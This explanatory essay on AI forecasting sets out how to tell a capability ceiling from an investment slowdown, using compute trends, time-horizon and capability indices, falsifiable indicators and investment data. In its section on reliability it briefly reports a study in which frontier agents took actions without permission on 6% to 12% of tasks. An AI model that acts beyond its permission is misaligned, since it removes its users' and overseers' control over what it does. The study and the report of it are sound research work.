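# How to tell a ceiling on AI capability from a slowdown in investment

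## Why two different slowdowns can look the same

Since 2020, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have made their systems more capable mostly by building them on a larger scale. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, the computing power used to train a leading language model has grown fivefold each year, and the cost of training 3.5-fold. There is little need to ask how money, computing power and capability are connected until capability grows more slowly.

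The same run of disappointing AI models can result from either a capability ceiling or a funding lull. A capability ceiling is a level that current methods do not pass, or pass only at sharply rising cost, even when inputs keep growing. A funding lull is a period when spending on AI development grows more slowly or falls for reasons other than a capability ceiling.

### From money to a tested model

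Money buys chips and the buildings and electricity they need. When running, the chips supply computing power, or compute. Developers use part of their compute to serve customers and the rest, called research compute, to train models and run experiments. Training compute means only the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Research compute and better methods together produce a new model, which outsiders then test and customers start to use.

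Getting chips to run takes longest, and the wait grows with the sum. Epoch AI estimated it for different levels of investment:

| What has to happen | Investment | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
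| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

By this estimate, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. Construction records roughly fit the middle rows. At the sites Epoch AI tracks, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, enough for about a million US homes, ranges from 1 to 3.6 years, though the shortest figure is a company's own projection. Waiting for electricity can delay a site. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the shell of a data centre in most US markets, but a national average of four years for getting power to it.

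A developer can avoid most of this by renting chips that someone else has installed. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If the building already stands, a chip starts work perhaps one or two quarters after it is sold, the range that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes. Renting depends on there being spare capacity. OpenAI used an estimated 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, which left plenty of room to rent more, but that room shrinks each year that the leading developers' compute use grows faster than the industry's total.

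Developers then have to turn the compute into a model. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers, and most research compute never goes directly into a released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put final training runs at 9.6% of research spending for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and unreleased models. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data, lasts weeks or months, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*. The length of training runs has been growing by a factor of 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects it to stop growing at around nine months, because past that point a developer does better to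 start later with newer chips and methods. When Denain and Wu matched spending to models, they allowed a gap of one quarter.

The other main input is algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lets the same compute produce a more capable model. Researchers usually measure it by how much less compute a developer needs to reach an old level of capability. Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold saving each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Much of the saving may come from better training data rather than from algorithms in the strict sense.

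Testing is quick by comparison. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, though it does not test every release. Adoption is slower and varies much more. Bengio and colleagues report that coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years, whereas diagnostic systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years to reach widespread use. The links overlap, so we can add them up only roughly, but a decision to rent more chips can affect a tested model within a year, while a decision to build a gigawatt site takes about two and a half to three years.

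### Two measures of capability

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the test, which uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software. Testers time skilled people on most of the tasks, then run the model on each task six times.

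Suppose a model succeeds in 89% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, 80% at 30-minute tasks, 67% at one-hour tasks, 33% at four-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. The testers fit an S-shaped logistic curve to these results. The curve crosses 50% at two hours, so the model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, even though no task takes exactly two hours. The curve crosses 80% at 30 minutes, which is the model's 80% time horizon.

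The time the model itself spends working is usually several times shorter than either number. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI estimates for each model from its results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, so that a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ECI of 140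 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72% respectively. Because some models have been tested on several benchmarks, Epoch AI can compare two models that never took the same test.

The index's units are arbitrary: Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. At the index's launch, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. This conversion is loose because time horizons have wide error bars and differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work (METR, 2026).

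### Three kinds of ceiling

A flat stretch on either measure may reflect a limit of one method, of all current methods together, or of the test.

The usual example of a single method reaching its limits is pre-training on ever more text. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and developers already train on datasets approaching that size. They also cite GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it had improved about as much as past experience with larger training runs predicted. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run then used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Meanwhile, OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. Developers had found that the money was better spent on reasoning models, which work through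 a problem in steps before they answer. Since the first one appeared in September 2024, the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning, so someone who tracked only the older kind would have missed most of the progress.

A full capability ceiling applies to all current methods at once, but it need not stop progress entirely. It could instead make further gains much more expensive, as an older analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates. Raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of its computer programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%, but a billion-dollar version would reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar version 90%. Users had already beaten those figures by applying existing models more inventively, so the limit applied to only one way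 of spending money. Establishing a ceiling on all current methods requires showing that no other method is making up for the slowdown, which is much harder than showing that one method's gains have levelled off.

Progress can also appear to slow because a test is saturated, meaning that its top scores are so near the maximum that it can no longer show improvement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) adds that errors in a benchmark can hold scores below 100%, so a plateau at, say, 93% might be mistaken for a real limit of the models. Since May 2026, METR has marked time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set of tasks, so models past that point could be improving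 as fast as ever without its chart showing it.

### One curve, two causes

Suppose the test is sound and the curve of capability against date really has bent. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, supply the algebra that shows why the curve alone cannot settle the cause. They treat the time horizon as depending on training compute multiplied by a factor for algorithmic progress. It follows that

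growth of time horizon = yield × (growth of training compute + growth of the algorithmic factor)

with all growth rates on a logarithmic scale. The yield is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when that multiplied compute rises by 1%. A capability ceiling lowers the yield, or leaves researchers unable to improve the algorithms however much they experiment. A funding lull lowers the growth of compute. A chart of capability against date gives only the left-hand side.

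A slowdown in investment would probably slow algorithmic progress too, which makes it harder to distinguish from a ceiling on capability. Whitfill and colleagues assume that, after a short adjustment, algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of compute for experiments. If research compute then grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. This assumption is contestable because it leaves out the contribution of researchers, human or AI. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some independent support for a link with scale. It attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with scale. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language models. In small experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at one scale, and 26 times less at a scale thirty times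 larger. The paper's conclusion rests on a long extrapolation from experiments like these, and Epoch AI objects that models recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute. Still, a slowdown in investment could easily slow both compute growth and algorithmic progress, and an observer might then conclude that researchers had run out of ideas.

Suppose research compute quadruples every year and the time horizon doubles every seven months. A two-hour time horizon then grows to nearly 22 hours in two years. If investors pull back so that compute only doubles each year, and the yield stays the same, the doubling time stretches to 14 months and the time horizon reaches about six and a half hours after two years. If compute keeps quadrupling but the yield falls by half, the doubling time is also 14 months and the time horizon again reaches about six and a half hours. The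 two charts are identical, so a reader can tell them apart only by finding out how fast research compute grew and dividing by that rate to get the growth ratio.

AI progress stalls in one of the scenarios for 2030 that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up for Bengio and colleagues. The possible causes include diminishing returns from larger training runs and a significant drop in AI investment, and the outcome is the same either way.

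Delays make the two slowdowns even harder to tell apart. If investors cut back in 2027, sites already under construction could keep adding chips into 2029, and capability growth might slow only after spending had recovered. Even flat spending enlarges the stock of chips for years, as Epoch AI points out, so a lull in investment would more likely slow progress gradually than stop it suddenly. A ceiling that takes the form of rising costs also slows progress gradually.

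Each cause can also trigger the other. CSET saw early signs that diminishing returns were already reducing interest in larger models. When investors cut funding for that reason, the cut does not count as a funding lull, even though the budgets look the same. Conversely, a lab short of compute runs fewer experiments and may miss the idea that would have raised the ceiling.

### What the answer changes for a forecaster

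A lull ends once money returns and developers have had time to turn it into models. Forecasters can roughly estimate when that will happen. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028, to calculate the effect on the time horizon. They estimated that a model that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. These dates depend on the company's projections and on the assumption that the yield stays where it was between 2018 and 2025, but forecasters can revise them as new spending figures come in.

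At a ceiling, more money buys little until someone finds a new method, and there is no comparable table of lead times for that. The OECD's historical comparison is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. A forecaster who had blamed tight airline budgets would have kept predicting a recovery. Conversely, anyone who mistakes a lull in investment for a ceiling may stop preparing for more capable systems just as investors start to pay for the data centres that will train them.

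## Writing the test down before the evidence arrives

After a weak year for AI models, almost anyone can make the results fit the explanation they already favoured. We can guard against this by writing down beforehand what we would expect to see under a capability ceiling and under a funding lull, and what would count against each.

### What an indicator needs

A falsifiable indicator needs a named measure, a threshold, a date, a source that settles the question, and an outcome that counts against the person who proposed it. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, agreed in August 2026, comes close to this ideal. It is about whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year, relative to its previous peak, by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other.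 Government statisticians publish the figure that will settle the bet.

An indicator can have all five parts and still be a poor test if, for example, its threshold is in the wrong place. Two forecasters bet on slow progress, and would win if no more than one of a list of milestones occurred by the end of 2025. One of them later admitted, in a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, that they had never extended the existing trends to the deadline. If they had, they would have seen that they would lose unless progress slowed a lot. Anyone testing for a ceiling should first extend the trend to the deadline, then set the threshold well below the projected level.

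The source chosen to settle a forecast must also be able to measure the result when the forecast comes due. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by 31 December would be 24 hours (her median), up from 4 hours and 49 minutes. Within weeks METR put Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at about 12 hours, and Cotra conceded in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast already looked much too low. But the 95% interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra now guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, and doubted that her colleagues could build tasks to show it. A forecast can therefore be badly wrong without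 anyone being able to settle it. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* addresses part of this problem by switching to a new set of tasks if METR releases a clear successor of comparable difficulty.

Some measures shift as people use AI more. Cotra gave an example in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Suppose we track the share of open issues that AI, rather than humans, resolves on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and list faults in it. Once AI can handle one sort of issue, people hand it every issue of that sort, and only the issues it can't handle remain. The models could then improve a great deal without that share rising.

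Someone who believes in a ceiling could avoid most of these problems by predicting that, between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, the top ECI score will rise by less than 14 points while OpenAI's research compute, as Epoch AI estimates it, at least doubles each year. At the pace since reasoning models appeared, the score would rise by 28 points, so the threshold is half the trend. If compute grows that fast and the score rises by 14 points or more, the believer was wrong. If compute grows more slowly, the test is void, and the prediction to check is the one made by whoever expected a lull.

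### What each explanation predicts

The table gives predictions for six indicators. "Both" means compute growth slows and current methods also yield less. "Neither" covers continued progress and false alarms. A fast-feedback domain is work, such as programming, whose results people can check within minutes or days. The price of a fixed capability is the lowest cost of getting work of a set standard from any model.

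| Indicator | Ceiling | Funding lull | Both | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of research compute | Continues, at least at first | Slows or reverses | Slows or reverses | Continues |
| Flattening across model generations | At most developers, even with far more compute | Mainly where spending slowed, after a delay | At most developers | None on tests with room at the top |
| Growth ratio | Falls | Holds or rises | Falls | Holds, barring a false alarm |
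| Stalls below human level | On many tests, at several developers | Rare, though scores rise more slowly | On many tests | Rare |
| Results in fast-feedback domains | Dry up | Keep coming, more slowly | Dry up | Keep coming |
| Price of a fixed capability | Falls more slowly if ideas have run out | Keeps falling, perhaps more slowly | Falls much more slowly | Keeps falling |

Compute growth is the only row that clearly separates a ceiling from both causes at once. A fall in the growth ratio therefore can't rule out a lull, and a forecaster has to check investment as well. The price row is the weakest. A falling price doesn't rule out a ceiling, because engineers could keep making old abilities cheaper for years after they stop finding new ones.

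Like saturated tests, the end of a one-off boost can cause a false alarm. According to *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. The post attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up a sizeable fraction of compute. The boost from shifting compute to reinforcement learning ends when the shift is complete. The growth ratio could then fall even if investors kept paying and the methods still worked as well as they did before 2024.

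### How much a result should change the odds

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a ceiling at 20% and of a lull at 80%, or odds of 1 to 4. For each new piece of evidence, the forecaster multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under a ceiling divided by its probability under a lull.

METR then reports that the doubling time of the time horizon has lengthened. If that was equally likely under both explanations, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4, however striking the chart. Next the forecaster works out the growth ratio and finds that it has fallen. Suppose a fall has a probability of 0.6 under a ceiling and 0.1 under a lull. The likelihood ratio is 6, the odds become 6 to 4, and the chance of a ceiling is

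(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%

If the growth ratio had held, the chance of a ceiling would have fallen to 10% on the same numbers. A forecaster who would not have lowered the estimate in that case is not justified in raising it now.

The calculation assumes that one of the two explanations is true, and it overstates the chance of a ceiling by leaving out more mundane explanations, such as a false alarm. If the forecaster reserves 10% for a false alarm, the starting chances become 18% for a ceiling and 72% for a lull. If a false alarm lowers the measured growth ratio half the time, a fall in the ratio then raises the chance of a ceiling to only 47%.

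Counting the same evidence twice has a larger effect. Suppose many tests have also stalled below human level, and that this too has a probability of 0.6 under a ceiling and 0.1 under a lull. Multiplying by 6 again gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. But this multiplication is valid only if the two results are independent under each explanation, and they aren't if both come from the same benchmarks. Suppose that, once the growth ratio has fallen, a stall has a probability of 0.9 under a ceiling and 0.75 under a lull, because one faulty benchmark would produce both results. The second likelihood ratio is then only 1.2, and the chance of a ceiling rises from 60% to 64%.

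Published indicators overlap in this way. Cotra forecast an ECI of 169 for the end of 2026 and noted that this implied a score of about 85% on the main part of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that is also part of the index. Scoring the two forecasts separately would count much of the same evidence twice. The simplest precaution is to group indicators by the data behind them and count each group roughly once.

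### What people said they would watch

Around the start of 2025, the writer Steve Newman published *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, which describes a slow and a fast path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can cost-effectively replace humans in more than 95% of economic activity. On the fast path, the public should see major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. In March 2025, Thane Ruthenis, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argued in *A Bear Case* that no known method would lead to AGI. Cotra and Narayanan had their conversation in April. None of their items has all five parts, though several were specific enough to be proved wrong.

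All four were arguing about how soon very capable AI would arrive, and only Newman proposed an indicator about money. He expected spending on data centres to keep growing geometrically on the fast path. That prediction could have failed, but it appears to have held. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists an Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. On Newman's slow path, investment pulls back after progress has become harder, so the pullback would be a symptom of a ceiling. Ruthenis declined to predict that funding would stop in any given year, because he expected AI companies to keep raising money however poor the results. In the table's terms, he predicted a ceiling without a lull.

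Ruthenis's predictions fared worst in mathematics. He expected reports of AI making discoveries by itself to prove misleading or cherry-picked. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counts three problems from well-known lists that people solved with AI in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. METR considers this weak evidence that mathematics as a whole has sped up, but it is strong evidence against the idea that every such report would prove misleading.

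Ruthenis allowed that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of his predictions might no longer hold, but he never specified how much mathematics that would take. He also "mostly" expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, but said it might take years, so no result could have contradicted him. Models evidently hadn't beaten it by then, since in January 2026 Cotra was forecasting a score of about 80% for that December.

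On Newman's slow path, AI would struggle especially with problems that take people more than a few hours. The claim had a rough threshold and no date before 2035, but later results already count against it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes MirrorCode, a benchmark of long programming tasks from Epoch AI and METR. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one task in 14 hours for $251. The two organisations think the same task would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. The hardest tasks remained unsolved. Ruthenis had written that software agents, AI systems that carry out many steps by themselves, fail once a program becomes complex, and that agents playing games get stuck in loops. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the video game *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, though it needed about 112,000 steps over several months. In June its successor, Claude Fable, finished another Pokémon game in about 50 hours.

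Newman's predictions about agents in 2025 couldn't have distinguished the slow path from the fast one, because he expected mostly poor results that year on the slow path and mixed results on the fast one. Newport concluded in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that nobody yet knew how to build the digital employees people had been expecting, an outcome that was likely on either path. Newman's predictions for the two paths differ more clearly in 2026, when he expects agents on the fast path to be widely used for work without clear right answers. Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has since acknowledged mounting evidence that, on certain kinds of tasks, agents can work for very long periods with little or no help.

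Newman also expected models on the fast path to make fewer silly mistakes and to become harder to trick. In *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan tried to measure reliability separately from capability. They found that reliability is far behind accuracy and in some respects doesn't improve with newer models, according to a summary in Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*. GPT-5.5 committed medium or severe safety violations, such as taking actions without permission, on 6% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 12%.

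The most precise test in Cotra and Narayanan's conversation was also about reliability. Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would change his mind if a general personal assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026 that worked out of the box, sent emails, booked flights and was good enough that he would want to use it. He said this would be a big shift. The test has a date, a judge and an outcome that would count against him, although the threshold depends on his own taste. An agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding would also have convinced him, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. In August 2026, Cotra scored her own forecasts in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She was sure that no AI had organised a wedding from start to finish, and she could not point to a documented case of one organising a child's birthday party. So far Narayanan's doubts have held up better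 here than Ruthenis's did in mathematics.

Outsiders lack the data to check other items in the conversation. Cotra and Narayanan both wanted to see whether skills that a model learns in games and simulations carry over to messy real tasks, but Cotra pointed out that testing this requires knowing what the model was trained on. Narayanan would have taken it as very strong evidence if AI companies let their models lead teams and move large sums of money, but only the companies could show that they did. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) gives the nearest public figure, an estimate that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. The early 2026 figure fitted Newman's slow path, which allows for a factor of two, but it was rising.

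Newman wanted to see a larger model bring an advance about as big as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, preferably before the end of 2025. This test was specific enough to fail, and it failed. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) found no very large jumps that year, including GPT-5, although the doubling time of the time horizon had shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135. Ruthenis had predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. His prediction was harder to test because he also expected "meaningless benchmark jumps", so he could have dismissed any rise in scores. He also meant a model with about a hundred times GPT-4's compute, and he suspected, correctly, that OpenAI would give the name GPT-5 to a different model.

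The rest of Newman's list has no thresholds. He looked for adoption beyond early enthusiasts, agents that could draft a marketing campaign from a company's internal documents, and one breakthrough a year on a par with reasoning models. Two people could follow the news closely for two years and still disagree about whether each had happened.

### How such tests go wrong

People tend to move thresholds once a model gets near them. In the comments under Newman's list, Ruthenis and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected much faster progress, tried to agree on a result that would change Ruthenis's mind, an exercise Ruthenis called "a cursed problem". Ruthenis first offered the invention of a new field of science, but Kokotajlo objected that by then there would be little time left to act on the news. Ruthenis then proposed a model that could solve ever more complex research problems the longer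 it thought, with almost no extra human supervision. He added that thinking for longer had to help much more than making many attempts in parallel. Otherwise OpenAI's o3 might already have passed, by answering thousands of times and submitting the most common answer. He also excluded mathematics benchmarks, since a model could score well on them by generating proofs and checking each one. These exclusions narrowed the test, but he wasn't moving the goalposts, because he stated them openly and before the result.

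Estimates of the baseline can change too, and anyone who revises one end of a comparison should revise the other. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, included estimates of how much AI was speeding up AI research. When its authors graded it, they compared a new estimate for February 2026 with their old one for April 2025, which they now thought was too high. One of the graders explained in a comment on Newman's site, Second Thoughts, that this was the main reason for a very low score on that item.

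Words like "disappointing" can track changes in opinion rather than in capability. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) describes how opinion swung from excitement at the start of 2025 to doubt later that year and back to alarm in early 2026, while the models steadily became more useful. A forecaster who had written "if the next models disappoint" would have declared a ceiling in 2025 and withdrawn the claim a few months later. A vague prediction that already exists can still be graded fairly. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which checks the forecasts in a 2024 essay, grades each ambiguous claim on what a careful reader would have taken it to mean at the time, rather than on the reading that is easiest to defend now.

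Even a carefully worded prediction can leave room for dispute about whether it came true. Cotra had given AI a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science by the end of 2026. In the summer she said this had happened. Several people replied that AI could find the proofs but couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, and she settled on saying that the prediction had been beaten in spirit.

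With enough benchmarks to choose from, a writer can usually find one that has stalled. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the forecasters Epoch surveyed expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the end of 2025. The actual top score was 81%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the same forecasters expected too little progress. A writer could have cited the first result as evidence of a slowdown or the second as evidence of acceleration. The ECI drew on 37 benchmarks when Cotra made her forecast. If each had an independent 5% chance of stalling in a given year, the chance that at least one would stall is 1 − 0.95^37, or about 85%. A forecaster should therefore name the whole set of benchmarks in advance and state what share of them has to stall.

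Insisting on precision introduces a bias. Cotra picked her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and she notes that this also makes them easier for AI. A list of only such tasks would tend to miss a ceiling on messier work. Narayanan has a related complaint about forecasting. He finds questions with clear yes-or-no answers very narrow, and would rather collect many indicators and use human judgement to decide which worldview fits them better. But judgement brings back the leeway that the five parts are meant to remove. A workable compromise is to include a few untidy tasks, such as the wedding, and to name the judge before anyone has tried them.

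## Measuring whether investment has slowed

Research compute is the best input for telling a slowdown in investment from a ceiling on capability, but few developers publish how much they use. Forecasters have to estimate it from less direct measures, which are available sooner and have different sources of error. The table lists these measures from least to most direct.

| Measure | Who publishes it | How late it arrives | How it misleads |
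| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announced deals | Companies and the press | At once, often years before any chip runs | Totals mix firm minimums with upper limits |
| Share prices | Stock exchanges | At once | Prices can fall because a company plans to spend more |
| Capital spending | Cloud companies, in quarterly results | About a month after the quarter | It includes buildings, power and equipment for other uses |
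| Chips delivered | Chipmakers, with totals by Epoch AI | One to two months after the quarter | Chips may wait for a building or electricity |
| Working capacity | A few developers, with estimates by Epoch AI | Up to about five months | Serving customers uses much of it |
| Research compute | A few developers, in share prospectuses | Four months or more | Companies report dollars, not operations |
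| Compute in the largest training runs | Epoch AI, from estimates | After a model's release, if at all | It omits experiments, which take most of the research budget |

### What each measure leaves out

Announced deals overstate investment the most. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock-market listing, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) adds up the computing contracts in it to roughly $800 billion. That total runs to 2036 and includes minimums, maximums and estimates. Some deals also overlap. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026) reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, which will fill its data centres with Nvidia chips. Adding up both sides of that arrangement counts some of the money twice.

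Capital spending, or capex, is money that companies have spent on long-lived assets. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capex of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. These four are the largest hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud data centres. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from about $640 billion planned in January. They have given few figures for 2027 so far. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. In August, Nvidia's interim chief executive Colette Kress forecast $1.3 trillion for the five largest hyperscalers, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026), an article on a German investors' site.

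Estimates of capex differ even for the same quarter. The German article reports $203 billion for the third quarter, more than double the year before. Most of the gap between the counts is in the figure for Microsoft, probably because one count leaves out equipment that Microsoft leases. Capex also pays for more than chips. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure that quarter went on servers and networking, and the rest on data centres. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some capex across the industry pays for future capacity and for the upkeep of existing systems.

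Chip sales are a more direct measure of compute. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI doesn't find the change statistically significant and suggests it may reflect a gap between chip generations. Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

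Working capacity is harder to observe, and the owner of a data centre may not be its user. For example, SpaceXAI built the Colossus 1 site in Memphis and agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic. OpenAI is the easiest developer to follow because it disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents. That capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates from these figures that OpenAI's computing power rose from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 400,000 and then 1.7 million, or roughly fourfold a year. An estimate based on media reports of OpenAI's cloud bill is broadly similar.

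Training compute is the tightest measure, but it also has the biggest gaps. If it keeps growing about fivefold a year, the rate that Bengio and colleagues also give, training runs in 2030 will be roughly 3,000 times larger than today's. But data on closed models have been scarce since early 2025, and a developer can shift compute from one giant training run to many experiments, as OpenAI did around GPT-5. Growth may also slow because longer training runs, which have supplied about a third of it since 2018, are expected by Epoch AI to reach their useful limit around 2027. Unless developers make up for that with more chips, growth could drop from fivefold to three- or fourfold a year while budgets keep rising as before.

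### Why money and compute come apart

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate both spending and capacity for the United States:

| Year | Spending on AI compute | Growth | Capacity in H100 equivalents | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $36.9 billion | – | 1.09 million | – |
| 2024 | $90.5 billion | 145% | 3.41 million | 212% |
| 2025 | $219.2 billion | 142% | 10.7 million | 214% |

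Dividing spending by compute shows that a unit of compute became a little over 20% cheaper each year. The spending column is estimated, however, not taken from records of payments. Korinek and McKelvey start from the electricity that data centres use, estimate the hours each type of chip ran, and multiply by a fixed rental price for that type. All of the fall in price therefore comes from the move to newer chips. If investors panicked and rental prices collapsed, this method would show no drop in spending as long as the chips kept running. A cross-check based on worldwide chip sales gives faster growth in spending, at 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025.

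Epoch AI measures the price of new chips more directly and finds that performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. If spending on chips fell by 20%, buyers would still get 0.8 × 1.49 = 1.19 times as much new computing power as the year before. Spending would have to fall by about a third before that amount shrank. But the gains have been uneven. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A spending cut between two chip generations would therefore reduce new computing power by almost the same percentage.

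Spending can also grow faster than compute. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of renting computing power has historically dropped by around 30% a year, but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Developers who rented at the new prices got less compute for each dollar.

Total compute can keep growing while research compute stays flat, because the same chips also serve customers. If a developer triples its compute from 100 to 300 units in a year, and the share that serves customers rises from a half to five sixths, research still gets 50 units. A forecaster who saw only the total would conclude that inputs were growing quickly, and would attribute any slowdown in the models to a ceiling. Korinek and McKelvey couldn't detect such a shift because they had so little data on the split that they assumed it was half and half.

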